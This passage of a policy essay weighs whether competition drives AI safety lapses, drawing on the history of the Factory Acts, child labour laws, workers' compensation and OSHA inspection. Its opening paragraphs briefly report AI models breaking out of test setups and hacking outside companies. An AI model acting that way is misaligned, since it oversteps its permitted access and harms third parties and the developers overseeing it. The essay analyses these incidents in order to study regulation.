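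This shows that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. It is evidence of a race only if competitive pressure is the reason they were inadequate, since a badly run monopoly could also fail to notice a message board. Evidence of that pressure would be that OpenAI considered better isolation or monitoring and rejected it to save time, or that it cut the staff who would have noticed the message board in order to speed up a release. The time needed to add the missing safeguard also matters. A race is a good explanation for its absence if adding it would have delayed a model by three months, but carelessness is a better one if an engineer could have added it in an afternoon.

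Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Meta's Muse model hacked another company, which Meta blamed on a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm. Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. The number of accidents doesn't show whether the four companies were hurrying under the same pressure, whether nobody yet knows how to contain agents that are good at hacking, or whether the companies all made the same mistake in setting up their tests.

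*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) takes a position between calculation and carelessness, arguing that organisations drift into danger without anybody deciding to accept it. NASA engineers saw erosion in the space shuttle's seals on flight after flight, and each safe landing made the next launch easier to approve, until *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. The shuttle programme was behind schedule, though nobody there was weighing a rival's launch date against seven lives. Schedule pressure is one of four causes the paper identifies, along with false confidence from past success, information that doesn't reach the people in charge, and weak outside oversight.

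NASA faced schedule pressure even though no competitor sold shuttle flights. In AI, much of that pressure comes from competitors, so a race can work through drift, without anyone deciding to trade safety for speed. This makes its effects harder to find in the records. Relieving the pressure between rivals would remove only one of the four causes, and the other three could still produce an accident at a company with no rivals.

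An investigator could test whether competition contributes to safety lapses by checking when and in which teams they occur. It probably does if lapses become more common in the weeks before a rival's expected launch, or in teams whose deadlines have just been moved earlier. If lapses are spread evenly over the year and across teams with and without deadlines, competition probably isn't contributing, and inspections or compulsory incident reports would do more good than a rule about pace.

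## Working hours and child labour: whether the law ended the practice

People who want binding safety rules often cite the British Factory Acts, which limited child labour in textile mills. The mills eventually stopped employing small children, but some economic historians think this was mostly because of new machines and rising family incomes, and that the Acts had little lasting effect.

### What the Acts required

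Parliament first legislated for mill children in 1802, with an Act for the pauper apprentices whom parishes sent to work in mills for their keep. It relied on unpaid visitors chosen by local magistrates. According to the University of Oxford's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, magistrates gradually stopped appointing visitors, those who remained rarely reported, and more and more mill owners failed to register. Sir Robert Peel, who had promoted the Act, was one of the few who kept registering. An 1819 Act set a minimum age of nine and a twelve-hour limit in cotton mills, but it too lacked adequate inspection, according to The Peel Web's *The Factory Question*. Mill owners who obeyed these laws therefore could not be sure that their rivals would do the same.

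The three Acts that people usually cite applied to textile mills, with some exceptions.

| Act | Minimum age | Children under 13 | Ages 13 to 17 | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | 9 | 9 hours a day, plus 2 of school | 12 hours a day | No limit |
| 1844 | 8 | 6.5 hours a day, plus 3 of school | 12 hours a day | 12 hours a day |
| 1847 | 8 | As in 1844 | 10 hours a day | 10 hours a day |

None of these Acts prohibited child labour, and the 1844 Act even lowered the minimum age. It created the "half-timer", a child who divided each day between the mill and a school. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) notes that a mill could instead employ a child for ten hours on three alternate days, with five hours of school on the days between.

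The Acts didn't limit men's hours, but many mills couldn't run for long without women and adolescents. After 1847 some owners kept their machines going by working these employees in staggered shifts, which inspectors found very hard to check. In 1850 Parliament gave the mills an extra half-hour in exchange for a fixed working day.

### Four inspectors

The *Factories Act 1833* was the first to provide salaried inspectors. They worked for the Crown and each covered a large part of the country, so they depended less on the goodwill of local mill owners than the old visitors had. Under the Act, an inspector or magistrate could imprison someone for two months for refusing to pay a penalty.

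But only four inspectors, with some assistants, covered thousands of mills. According to *Factory Act Legislation*, a Victorian history, the inspectors' 1835 reports show that they convicted one mill owner in eleven. The book blames hostile magistrates, who often had interests in the trade, for the low figure. If an owner who broke the law all year faced the same risk, a fine would have deterred him only if it was more than eleven times what he saved that year by breaking it.

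The Act set fines of between £1 and £20. A list of prosecutions at The National Archives includes William Kirk of Burnley, who employed two adolescents without the surgeon's certificates the law required. He paid a £3 fine and £1 in costs, and escaped a further summons because trade was bad. Four pounds was more than a year's pay for a child working half-time at Quarry Bank, a Cheshire cotton mill that paid these children 1s 3d a week in 1851. It would have been a small expense for the mill, which had about 400 workers. Tuttle, an economic historian at Lake Forest College, treats the law as an implicit tax on employing children and considers it low compared with the wages or profits the children brought in.

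Historians disagree about how well the inspectors did. In 1984 A. E. Peacock published a paper on the successful prosecution of the Factory Acts between 1833 and 1855. Bartrip (1985) replied to it in *Success or failure?*, and Nardinelli (1985) suggested an explanation for the record in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*. The inspectors' performance is hard to judge partly because a conviction rate is a poor measure of enforcement. An inspector who prosecutes only the strongest cases will win nearly all of them, even if most offenders are never taken to court. A better measure would be how many illegally employed children he found on surprise visits, and whether that number fell.

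The inspectors' reports are mixed. In one that The Peel Web reproduces, Leonard Horner, who inspected mills for 26 years, says that most mills fairly observed the main provisions, but that he had to prosecute in many other cases and expected little improvement until Parliament amended the law. Martin, in *Leonard Horner*, judges the inspectorate a success. She notes that opponents had predicted the Acts would ruin the British economy, but they didn't, and that by the end of the century similar laws covered women and children in all the major branches of manufacturing. This is good evidence that industry could survive under the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules changed its practices.

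### Whether child labour was already falling

The best-known sceptical study is Nardinelli's *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980). He uses parliamentary inquiries and inspectors' returns to argue that the employment of children under 13 in textile mills was declining before 1833, and that the Acts at most hastened the decline. He attributes the decline to rising family incomes, the self-acting mule (a more automatic spinning machine) and the move from water to steam power. Water mills stood beside fast rivers, often far from any town, and relied more on children. Nardinelli roughly estimates that in 1835 children made up 21% of the workers in water mills and 14% in steam mills. A shift to steam would therefore lower the share of children without any law.

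Other surveys also show an early decline. Galbi (1994), in *Child Labor and the Division of Labor in the Early English Cotton Mills*, reports that children made up two-thirds of the workforce on powered machinery in a 1788 survey of water mills, whereas under-18s made up 43% in an 1835 survey of cotton mills. Between the late 1810s and 1835, the share of under-18s fell from 47% to 39% in Manchester and from 58% to 36% in Stockport. Galbi argues that one cause was the growing supply of experienced adults. The first mills hired children partly because adults without factory experience made poor factory workers, and later mills could hire those children as trained adults once they had grown up.

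Opponents of regulation still quote Nardinelli's conclusion, as Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the day 4165* (2023) does: "The Factory Acts, then, did not cause the long-term decline in child labor."

The timing of the next fall fits Galbi's argument less well, though. He notes that inspectors didn't begin to enforce the 1833 Act until after the 1835 count. In the figures Tuttle reproduces, children under 13 made up 13.4% of mill workers in 1835 and 4.7% in 1838. The age groups differ from Galbi's, but a fall of almost two-thirds in three years, after decades of slower decline, looks like the effect of enforcement.

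Lying about children's ages could also explain this. England and Wales began to register births only in 1837, so in the Act's early years surgeons had to judge a child's age largely from appearance. A twelve-year-old who passed for thirteen could work twelve hours instead of nine, which suited the mill owner and often the parents.

A study by You and Tertzakian avoids some of this difficulty by using the mills' own records. At the Strutt mills in Derbyshire, children under 13 made up 17.9% of the workforce in 1838 and 22% in 1841, when inspectors were reporting a national average below 10%. When You and Tertzakian looked up children from the Strutt and Quarry Bank records in the 1851 census, they found that it had missed about a third of them. Correcting only the cotton figures for this undercount gives a total of 58,000 children under 13 across the textile industries in 1851, slightly more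 than the 56,000 that inspectors counted in 1835.

That correction is based on two unusually large firms, and a census may also include children who worked at home, whom factory inspectors didn't count. The textile workforce had also grown since 1835, so children's share of it may still have fallen. But the figures make it unlikely that either machinery or the early Acts had ended child labour in the mills by mid-century. By 1851, improvements to the throstle, a type of spinning machine, meant that Quarry Bank no longer needed children in its throstle rooms, but the mill still employed them in winding, carding and mule spinning.

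The law also shortened children's working day, which a count of child workers doesn't show. If the 56,000 children of 1835 worked twelve hours a day, and the 58,000 of 1851 worked the legal six and a half, the total hours of child labour fell by 44% even though the number of children rose. That is an upper estimate of the fall, since some mills will have broken the law in 1851 and some children will have worked less than twelve hours in 1835. New machinery would not have led mills to send their youngest workers to school for three hours a day, as the law required. Quarry Bank kept age certificates and school attendance records for its half-timers, and paid them exactly half the starting wage for full-time work. The Acts probably changed how children worked in mills more than they reduced the number working there.

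The half-time rule may have increased the number of under-13s at work, because a mill needed two half-timers to fill one full day. In Tuttle's figures, the share of under-13s rose from 4.6% in 1850 to 10.4% in 1869. Nardinelli attributes this growth partly to the mills' need to make up the lost hours. The rise counts against both the view that the law had ended child labour by 1850 and the view that technology was steadily ending it.

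### Steam mills against water mills

Marvel (1977) argues in *Factory Regulation* that the 1833 Act favoured large steam-powered mills over water-powered ones. Water mills lost time when their rivers ran low or flooded, and their owners wanted to make it up with long days afterwards. They also employed more children, as Nardinelli's estimate shows. A limit on children's hours therefore raised their costs more than those of steam mills in Manchester, and if some water mills cut their output, the steam mills could sell more yarn at a higher price. Sacks suspects something similar about AI law.

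A firm's size may have mattered more than its source of power. Quarry Bank had installed a 100-horsepower waterwheel in 1819, and it went on employing children for decades after 1833. Large firms, You and Tertzakian suggest, could more easily pay for schools and organise shifts of half-timers.

Marvel's argument about who gained from the Act can be right whether or not children gained too. A steam-mill owner who supported the law to hurt his rivals could still have helped the children in their mills. But Parliament exempted silk mills, which had the highest proportion of child workers in the industry, from most of the limits on child labour. This suggests that Parliament regulated less where regulation would have cost employers most. Such a law will often appear to succeed because it requires little that employers aren't already prepared to do.

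### Crediting a law with an earlier trend

At the Strutt mills, the share of children under 13 fell from 22% in 1841 to 11.5% in March 1844, before Parliament passed the second Act that June. Someone who saw only the years would probably credit the Act with the fall. It is a common mistake to compare child labour before and after a law and credit the law with the whole difference.

A law can also distort the comparison before it takes effect. An 1874 Act raised the ages at which children could work half-time, but exempted those who started before 1875. Nardinelli says that many children therefore started work before the deadline, so child employment jumped in 1874. Using that year as the starting point would exaggerate the later fall.

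American evidence allows a better comparison because states set their minimum working ages at different times, before any lasting federal law. Child labour began to decline early there too. Whaples, an economic historian at Wake Forest University, cites research that dates the decline from as early as 1840, long before most states had a minimum working age.

Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, uses the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to separate the effect of minimum ages for factory work from that of other changes. In states that adopted a minimum age of 14, she measures how the gap in factory work between 13-year-olds, who were covered, and 14-year-olds, who weren't, changed over time. She then compares this with the change in the same gap in states without the limit. Economists call this a triple difference. The following example uses invented figures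 for the percentage of children in factory work to show why the comparison matters.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 13, state with a new limit | 12 | 6 | −6 |
| Age 14, same state | 16 | 11 | −5 |
| Age 13, state without a limit | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Age 14, state without a limit | 14 | 10.5 | −3.5 |

The top row alone overstates the law's effect. In the state with the law, the rate for 13-year-olds fell by 6 points, but the rate for 14-year-olds, whom the law didn't cover, fell by 5, a difference of 1 point. In the state without the law, the rate for 13-year-olds also fell by half a point more than the rate for 14-year-olds. Subtracting that from the 1-point difference leaves half a point attributable to the law, a twelfth of the 6-point drop.

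The share of American children aged 10 to 15 with an occupation fell by more than 75% between 1880 and 1930. Moehling concludes that minimum age laws contributed little to this decline. However, her comparison of 13- and 14-year-olds would exaggerate the laws' effect if factories replaced the younger children with the older ones, and would miss part of it if factories stopped hiring both to avoid arguments about their ages.

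Goldin (1988), in *Maximum Hours Legislation and Female Employment*, reaches a similar conclusion about adults. She studied state limits on women's working hours from 1848 to the 1920s and found that they shortened scheduled hours in 1920 only slightly. Men's hours were shorter by about as much in the same states, although the laws didn't apply to men. Factories may have closed for everyone once the women had to go home. Goldin's explanation is that workers in general wanted shorter hours, and that the laws resulted from this. Workplaces that employed hardly any women could provide a test. If men's hours fell just as much there, the law probably wasn't the cause.

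### Why later studies find larger effects

Moehling had only census samples. Russo and Feigenbaum (2020), in *Regulating Child Labor*, used complete census records from 1880 to 1930 and found that child labour laws and compulsory schooling laws both had large effects. The effects were strongest in big cities and among the children of immigrants and of textile and other factory workers. They were mixed for rural white children and black children, whom reformers hadn't explicitly targeted.

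Sample size could explain part of the disagreement. A triple difference compares eight groups, one for each combination of two ages, two kinds of state and two dates. If each group contains 1,000 children and about 5% of them work in factories, the estimate has a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of about 2 percentage points. A study could then easily miss the effect of a law that cut the rate from 5% to 3%, removing two-fifths of the child workers from the factories. With 100,000 children in each group, the standard error falls to 0.2 points.

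The studies also cover different periods. Moehling's data stop in 1910, when many states had a minimum working age but few reliable ways to check children's ages. Fagernäs (2014), in *Papers, please!*, used data from 1910 to 1930 and found that minimum-age laws were twice as effective in reducing under-age work among children born where the law required birth registration. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *The proof of life* (2025) reports that birth registration reduced child labour by 5 percentage points. An average across states with and without birth registration will understate the effect of an enforceable law, though it may be a fair estimate of the effect of the laws most states had.

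A law can also have a large effect on the children it covers and still explain little of the national decline. In 1910, 72% of working children aged 10 to 15 were in agriculture, which the factory limits didn't cover, so most child workers would have remained even if the limits had ended child labour in factories. Moehling and the later studies therefore appear to conflict partly because what caused the national decline is a different question from how the law affected factory work in the cities.

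This evidence doesn't settle how large the laws' effect was. Parents who knew that a job was illegal had a reason to hide it from the census-taker, and the children missing from the 1851 British census show how many can go unrecorded. If American parents hid more jobs in states with stricter laws, even a complete census would make those laws look more effective than they were.

### What a law can add to a decline

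A law can still matter when a practice is already dying out, though sceptics often conclude otherwise. The last firms to give it up may be very different from the average firm. Suppose that nine mills in ten have stopped working children at night. A law that stops the tenth changes the national figure very little, but it matters greatly to the children in that mill and protects the other nine mills from being undercut. The large effects that Russo and Feigenbaum find in cities and textile families fit this account, since that is where children still had factory jobs to lose.

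A law may also stop a practice from returning. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* models workers who compete with children for jobs and want a ban unless their own children earn much of the family's income. When skilled work begins to pay better, parents have fewer children and send them to school, so they lose less from a ban and have more reason to support one. Once a ban is in force, other parents have less reason to raise large families of child workers, so support for it lasts. In this account, economic change helps to produce the law, so we would expect child labour to start declining before the law passes. The British record only partly supports the idea that a law prevents a return, because the half-time rule limited children's hours but didn't stop the share of children in the mills from doubling after 1850.

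Schooling laws seem to make a minimum working age easier to enforce, perhaps because a teacher notices an absent child sooner than an inspector finds a working one. In *Compulsory Schooling Legislation and School Attendance in Turn-of-the-Century America*, Margo and Finegan (1996) compared older and younger 14-year-olds in 1900 and found a clear effect of compulsory schooling on attendance only in states that also had strong child labour laws.

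Evidence from poorer countries today supports the same conclusion. IZA World of Labor's *Does minimum age of employment regulation reduce child labor?* describes a study of 59 countries that looked for a jump in paid work at the age when it becomes legal. If a minimum age keeps children out of work, many should start when they reach it. The study found no convincing jump from minimum ages alone, but did find one where compulsory schooling ended at the same age. This test can't detect a law that gradually discourages child labour at every age, but the results suggest that a minimum age without inspectors or schools often has little effect, much like the British Act of 1802.

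### Evidence that an AI rule had worked

Anyone trying to show that an AI rule has improved safety will face the same problem, because methods for testing and securing models may improve anyway. A fall in accidents after the rule takes effect won't be enough, especially if accidents were already becoming rarer. A rule that covers only models above a certain size could provide better evidence. If it works, models just above the line should become safer faster than models just below it, whereas a better technique that everybody can use would help both groups. The gap between the groups should also change more than it does in a country without the rule. Investigators would need several years of records from before the rule, preferably from someone other than the developers, who have as much reason as mill owners to report that they comply. Investigators should also leave out the last months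 before the deadline, when developers might rush out models as families rushed children into mills in 1874. There may be too few frontier developers for a precise estimate. The best evidence may then be something that only the rule explains, such as a test that developers began on the day it became compulsory and run only on the models the rule covers, or a release that an examiner stopped because of a fault the developer had decided to ignore.

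## Workplace accidents: inspection, employer liability and wages

About 300 of every 100,000 American miners died at work each year around 1900, and about nine did a century later, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Safety codes and inspectors, which people who want AI rules often credit with improvements like this, are one of several possible causes. In the same period, employers began to pay for accidents through insurance, reformers exposed dangerous firms, and electric motors replaced the belts and shafts that had caught workers' arms. Some workers could also get higher pay for dangerous jobs. A legislator who hopes to repeat the improvement with AI needs to know which of these causes mattered, because they call for different laws.

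### The Triangle fire

On 25 March 1911 a fire broke out at the Triangle Shirtwaist Company, a blouse maker on the top three floors of a New York building. About 600 people were at work and 146 died, most of them women in their teens and early twenties. Murray, in *The Triangle Shirtwaist Factory Fire*, describes survivors' evidence about doors that would not open. Investigators found a charred piece of a door with its bolt sticking out in the debris on the ninth floor.

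Section 80 of New York's Labor Law already forbade employers to lock or bolt factory doors during working hours, though people sometimes describe the industry as having had no rules. The state had also employed factory inspectors since 1886 and had 26 by 1897, according to the U.S. Department of Labor. But the fine for a first conviction was only $50, so an owner who gained more than that by locking a door would have profited even if he was certain to be caught.

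Prosecutors charged the owners, Isaac Harris and Max Blanck, with manslaughter, which carried a heavier punishment. The judge told the jurors that they could convict only if the owners knew that the door was locked at the time. One juror said afterwards that he believed the door was locked, but the jury wasn't convinced that the owners knew, and it acquitted them. The victims' families sued for about $500,000 in total and eventually settled with the owners of the building for $75 per death. Harris and Blanck's insurance paid them about $400 per victim for their losses. In 1913 Blanck again locked a factory door during working hours and paid a $20 fine.

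Murray notes that conditions at Triangle were much like those in other factories. That fits a race to the bottom, but factories would also have looked alike if accidents cost owners little and each owner ignored his rivals.

In June 1911 New York set up a Factory Investigating Commission led by two of the state's most powerful legislators, Robert Wagner and Al Smith. The commission held 59 public hearings and heard 472 witnesses, and its staff investigated 3,385 workplaces. On surprise visits they found employers hiding children in lifts and sheds. The commission recommended more exits, automatic sprinklers and a ban on smoking in factories. In 1913 the state adopted several of its proposals, including new fire and safety rules, a ban on night work for women, and a reorganisation of the department that enforced the law.

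Frances Perkins, who saw people jump from the building and later directed investigations for the commission, called the new laws a turning point in American attitudes to social responsibility. Her judgement is about politics and doesn't show that fewer workers died. Perkins also took the commissioners to profitable factories with high safety standards, to show that other firms could afford the same precautions. If they could, competition can't have been the only thing stopping them.

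### Why employers rarely paid for accidents

Employers also had little to fear from injured workers' lawsuits. Under the common law, which judges develop through their decisions, an employer had to take due care. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation*, explain due care with a test based on the reasoning of an American judge, Learned Hand. An employer is negligent if preventing an accident would have cost less than the expected loss, which is the loss from the accident multiplied by the chance that it happens. Suppose an unguarded machine has a 1 in 200 chance each year of killing its operator, whose family would lose $10,000 in wages. The expected loss is $50 a year, so an employer who won't spend $5 a year on a guard is negligent.

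The worker or his family had to prove this, and the employer could still escape payment with any of three defences.

- Assumption of risk: the worker knew the danger when he took the job. A steeplejack who tripped and fell from a steeple would probably get nothing.
- The fellow-servant rule: another worker caused the accident, for example by propping a mine roof badly.
- Contributory negligence: the worker was careless himself, like a motorman who takes a bend too fast and hits a wall.

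The rationale for these defences was that a worker who knew about a danger could ask for more pay, and one who would not be compensated for injuries he caused himself had a reason to be careful. But a court case could take up to four years, and the witnesses often worked for the employer. In the early twentieth-century samples that Fishback and Kantor collected, more than two-fifths of the families of workers killed in accidents received nothing. Across all the families, the average payment was 56% of one year's earnings.

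### Putting a price on danger

Workers' compensation replaced disputes over fault with a fixed scale of payments. Forty-three states adopted it between 1911 and 1921, according to *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000). The payments covered at most two-thirds of lost wages. New York had adopted compensation in 1910, but its highest court struck the law down in the same month as the Triangle fire, ruling that it took employers' property without due process. The state's voters amended the state constitution in 1913 to allow such laws.

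The new payments made safety more profitable for employers but didn't make them bear the full cost of accidents. New Jersey's 1911 law gave the family of a worker on the national average wage about $1,840 if he died. The 56% of a year's wage paid under the old system would have been about $430. For the machine with a 1 in 200 chance of killing its operator, the employer's expected payment rose from $2.15 a year to $9.20. A $5 guard now paid for itself, which it hadn't before, but a $20 guard still didn't, even though it would have prevented an expected loss of $50 to the operator's family.

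Employers usually paid through insurance, so the effect also depended on how insurers set their premiums. Suppose a mill pays $2,000 a year in premiums and then halves its accidents. It saves up to $1,000 a year if its premium follows its own record, but almost nothing if every mill in the industry pays the same rate, because the benefit is spread over all of them. Aldrich reports that small companies paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate, and the new laws had little effect on them.

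Many employers supported the compensation laws that bound them. Fishback, an economist at the University of Arizona, explains that compensation made costs more predictable than jury awards did and reduced friction with workers, and that employers could recover some of the cost by paying non-union workers less. Like the Staffordshire potters, these employers wanted a law over their own industry, but their main reasons had little to do with careless rivals undercutting them.

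### Safer machines, deadlier coal mines

The evidence on whether compensation saved lives differs between industries. Fishback and Kantor describe a study by Chelius of deaths from machinery in 26 states between 1900 and 1940. The death rate fell where states adopted compensation or removed some of employers' defences. Buffum analysed the same deaths with more controls and found a smaller fall, which could have been due to chance. He also found that railroad accidents fell after a federal law limited the railroads' defences.

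Coal mining death rates were 28% higher under workers' compensation, according to Fishback's comparison of 23 states between 1903 and 1930. The comparison allowed for changes in coal prices, machinery, strikes and mining regulations. Buffum separately estimated an increase of 19%.

Fishback and Kantor think the miners took more risks. Many were paid by the ton, and a miner could load more coal by putting off propping the roof. Under the old law, if the roof fell on him, his employer could blame his carelessness and pay little or nothing. Under workers' compensation, he was sure of a payment. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss.

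Mine owners had more reason than before to prevent accidents, but they couldn't easily watch men in scattered underground rooms. A factory foreman could visit sixty workers in about two hours, while a mine foreman might need a day. Paying claims was therefore cheaper for mine owners than hiring enough supervisors. In factories and on railroads, employers could prevent many accidents by changing the machinery.

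One reason to doubt this explanation is that moral hazard should be weakest for fatal accidents, since a miner who dies doesn't benefit from the payment. Fishback and Kantor reply that a miner taking a risk doesn't know beforehand whether it will end in a sprained ankle or a death. However, they can't rule out that some of the increase came from better reporting of deaths. A reviewer quoted in Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation* was "not entirely convinced".

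In a 1990 study of modern fatal accidents, Moore and Viscusi found that workers' compensation reduces deaths. This doesn't directly contradict the coal result, because the study covers a later period and more than one industry. Most modern studies, however, find more non-fatal injuries when benefits are higher, perhaps because workers take more risks or report more of their injuries. An employer also gains more from preventing a death than a sprain.

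Together, these studies support liability where the party that pays for an accident can also prevent it cheaply. The same condition would apply to liability for AI harm.

### Crawford's argument for liability

Jason Crawford argues in *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally* (The Roots of Progress) that American factories became safer mainly because the law made accidents expensive. Companies responded by setting up safety departments, where engineers put guards on gears and designed locks that stopped a machine from starting without its guard. They also trained workers, some of whom resisted the new rules. As customers came to prefer safer equipment, toolmakers started fitting guards as standard.

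His figures for injuries per million hours worked, which he takes from a book by Aldrich, show large falls.

| Industry or company | Period | Start | End | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1907 to 1939 | 80.8 | 9.7 | 88% |
| Portland cement | 1909 to 1939 | 97.0 | 4.3 | 96% |
| Paper and pulp | 1920 to 1939 | 46.3 | 15.2 | 67% |
| DuPont | 1912 to 1937 | 43.2 | 1.9 | 96% |

The law does not account for all of this improvement. The steel figures start in 1907, but Pennsylvania, which had many steel mills, did not adopt workers' compensation until 1915. Some large companies, including US Steel and DuPont, also had safety programmes before the new laws. Shorter working weeks helped too, as did lower staff turnover, since new workers had far more accidents. After allowing for hours and turnover, Aldrich estimated that safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7% a year between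 1926 and 1945, or by about half in total. Some of that reduction might have happened even without workers' compensation.

Crawford's comparison between liability and regulation is also uneven, as he partly admits. States typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops, and juries often acquitted manufacturers, so he is comparing a liability law that employers had to obey with safety rules they could often ignore. Europe's stricter machine-guarding rules would be a fairer comparison, but he says he doesn't know how well they worked. Workers' compensation was itself a binding rule, since courts and state commissions could make employers pay. Unlike a safety code, it let employers choose which precautions to take.

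That freedom may be its most useful feature for a fast-changing technology. Crawford quotes Aldrich's view that it was "virtually impossible" to write safety laws that were both specific enough to enforce and flexible enough for many kinds of factory. New technology often made these laws obsolete soon after legislators wrote them. An AI law that prescribes a particular test could become obsolete even faster.

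### Detailed rules that saved lives

Some detailed rules did work. On American freight trains, workers used to step between moving cars to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes. The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers and air brakes. According to Aldrich, the rate at which coupling accidents killed American trainmen fell by 55%, from 1.73 per 1,000 around 1889 to 0.78 in 1901. In Britain, where the Act didn't apply, the rate fell by 21%, from 0.94 to 0.74. Railroads had begun installing the equipment in 1888 because it also raised productivity, so the Act probably sped up a change already under way. Later railroad rules achieved less because they dealt with smaller risks.

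Safety rules have a worse record in coal mining. Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, reports that only three state mining rules measurably reduced accidents: those that required foremen to visit workplaces more often, made miners use safer explosives, and banned riding on coal cars. All three dealt at least partly with miners' own behaviour, which fits the idea that miners controlled many of the dangers that compensation did not reduce.

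Spending on inspection also mattered, since coal states with larger inspection budgets per worker had fewer accidents. But states with larger mines tended to have smaller budgets and, though the evidence is weaker, narrower laws. Fishback concludes that large coal companies worked to weaken both. In 1919 the governor of West Virginia complained that mine inspectors' pay was "less than that of men who drive mules". The coal companies protected themselves by keeping regulation weak, whereas Sacks worries that big AI companies will use regulation against smaller rivals. A legislator who wants to guard against regulatory capture should therefore watch the inspectors' budget as well as the text of the law.

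A later law, the federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969, gave mine inspectors much more power. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspections under the act reduced deaths and injuries, while fines had a negligible effect. The simple model in which a firm compares the cost of safety with the expected fine doesn't easily explain this result. Inspectors may have helped mainly by finding dangers and getting mine owners to remove them, and the fines may have been too small to matter.

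### Extra pay for danger

Workers can also make danger expensive by refusing to do a risky job without a compensating wage difference. Economists measure it by comparing jobs that are alike except for their danger. Suppose that one job pays $1,000 a year more than another and carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. The price of the risk is

$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million per expected death.

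The $10 million is the total extra pay that 10,000 workers receive, at $1,000 each, for a danger that will kill one of them a year on average. It is not a price at which any of them would agree to die. An employer that can remove the danger for $600 a year per worker can stop paying the extra $1,000 and save $400. Econlib puts the total extra pay for risk in the United States at about $120 billion in 1990, more than 5% of all wages, so the effect can be large.

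However, workers can't demand extra pay for a danger they don't know about. Asbestos lawsuits came decades after workers first breathed the dust, and many companies hadn't known how dangerous it was. Workers with no better job to go to also find it hard to get extra pay. Triangle's workers went on strike in 1909 over safety as well as wages and hours, and the company dismissed 150 union sympathisers and hired newly arrived immigrants instead. People outside the firm get no extra pay for the risks it exposes them to.

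Some workers who know about a danger may still prefer the money. According to Crawford, only eleven of more than 50,000 strikes recorded in the American building and coal trades in the last two decades of the nineteenth century were directly about safety. At least six coal strikes opposed a safety measure. He concludes that most people find rare disasters hard to think about. Another possibility is that poor workers understood the risk but needed higher pay more than safety. If Crawford is right, a safety law helps workers avoid a mistake, but if they understood the risk, it may make them give up pay they would rather have than the added safety.

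When new compensation laws raised accident benefits, the wages of non-union coal and lumber workers fell, so those workers paid for part of their own insurance. Fishback and Kantor think they were still better off, because many had been unable to buy enough insurance themselves. Employers still have a reason to prevent accidents if each one's premium depends on its own accident record, because a safer employer then pays less for insurance than others paying the same wage.

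### Federal inspection since 1970

In 1970 Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which created a federal agency, OSHA, to set and enforce workplace standards. Aldrich reports that injuries in manufacturing had risen from 12.0 per million hours worked in 1960 to 15.2 in 1970, and links the rise to the economic boom. 1970 is therefore a misleading starting point, as 1874 is for British child labour.

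Early studies found that OSHA made little difference. Viscusi found no significant effect on injuries in the agency's first years, and only a modest one in a 1986 study using data up to 1983. Bartel and Thomas, cited by Fishback, suggest that OSHA survived despite such results because large and unionised employers lobbied for it. Aldrich, however, thinks OSHA and its counterpart for mines have on balance helped to reduce injuries.

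The effect of an inspection is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces where an accident has happened or someone has complained. These workplaces are therefore more dangerous than average to begin with, and their injury rates may fall after the inspection simply because an unusually bad year is rarely followed by another.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson studied workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (*Science*, 2012). They compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries than expected from the comparison group, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced jobs or sales,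 or made firms more likely to close.

This is stronger evidence for inspection than any before-and-after comparison, although it measures only what a visit adds. Both groups were under the same law and knew that an inspector might come, so the law's total effect could be larger. The result gives less support to the view that competition kept employers from improving safety. If the inspected firms became safer without losing sales, competition probably hadn't stopped them from acting sooner. They may not have noticed the hazards. However, a study of this size could miss a small loss of sales, which can matter in a competitive trade.

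Publicity can extend the effect of an inspection to firms that the inspector never visits. Missouri relied on publicity in an 1889 law, which let an official publish the names of firms that refused to remove dangers but did not let him fine them. The state added penalties two years later but left much of the inspecting to towns, and few of them did any, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.

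Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studies the press releases that OSHA began to issue in 2009 about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a set amount. Workplaces just above and just below that amount had broken the rules to much the same degree, so Johnson could compare what happened near each group. After a press release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry obeyed the rules better and had fewer injuries. He estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

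OSHA could publish these violations only because its inspectors had found them and the law had defined them. Johnson's result therefore supports adding publicity to inspection, but doesn't show that publicity could replace it. Publicity might also add less in AI, where there are only a few frontier developers and their accidents already get press coverage.

### Choosing the instrument for the danger

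Liability, detailed rules and inspection suit different dangers. Liability suits a danger that the company controls and that insurers or courts can measure, which is why it seems to have worked better in large factories than in coal mines. A detailed rule can work better when everyone knows the danger and a remedy already exists, as with railroad couplers. Where the people who create a danger don't notice it or don't pay for it, the Californian results support inspection. Many dangers of frontier AI don't yet have a remedy as reliable as the automatic coupler, so a law that prescribes a remedy is harder to justify than a power to inspect.

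Any of these instruments can fail if the state doesn't enforce it. When Connecticut considered factory inspection in 1886, opponents objected that inspectors would cost too much, expose trade secrets and weaken employers' voluntary efforts. The state passed a law the next year. Ten years later it still had only one factory inspector, even though the legislature had funded assistants.

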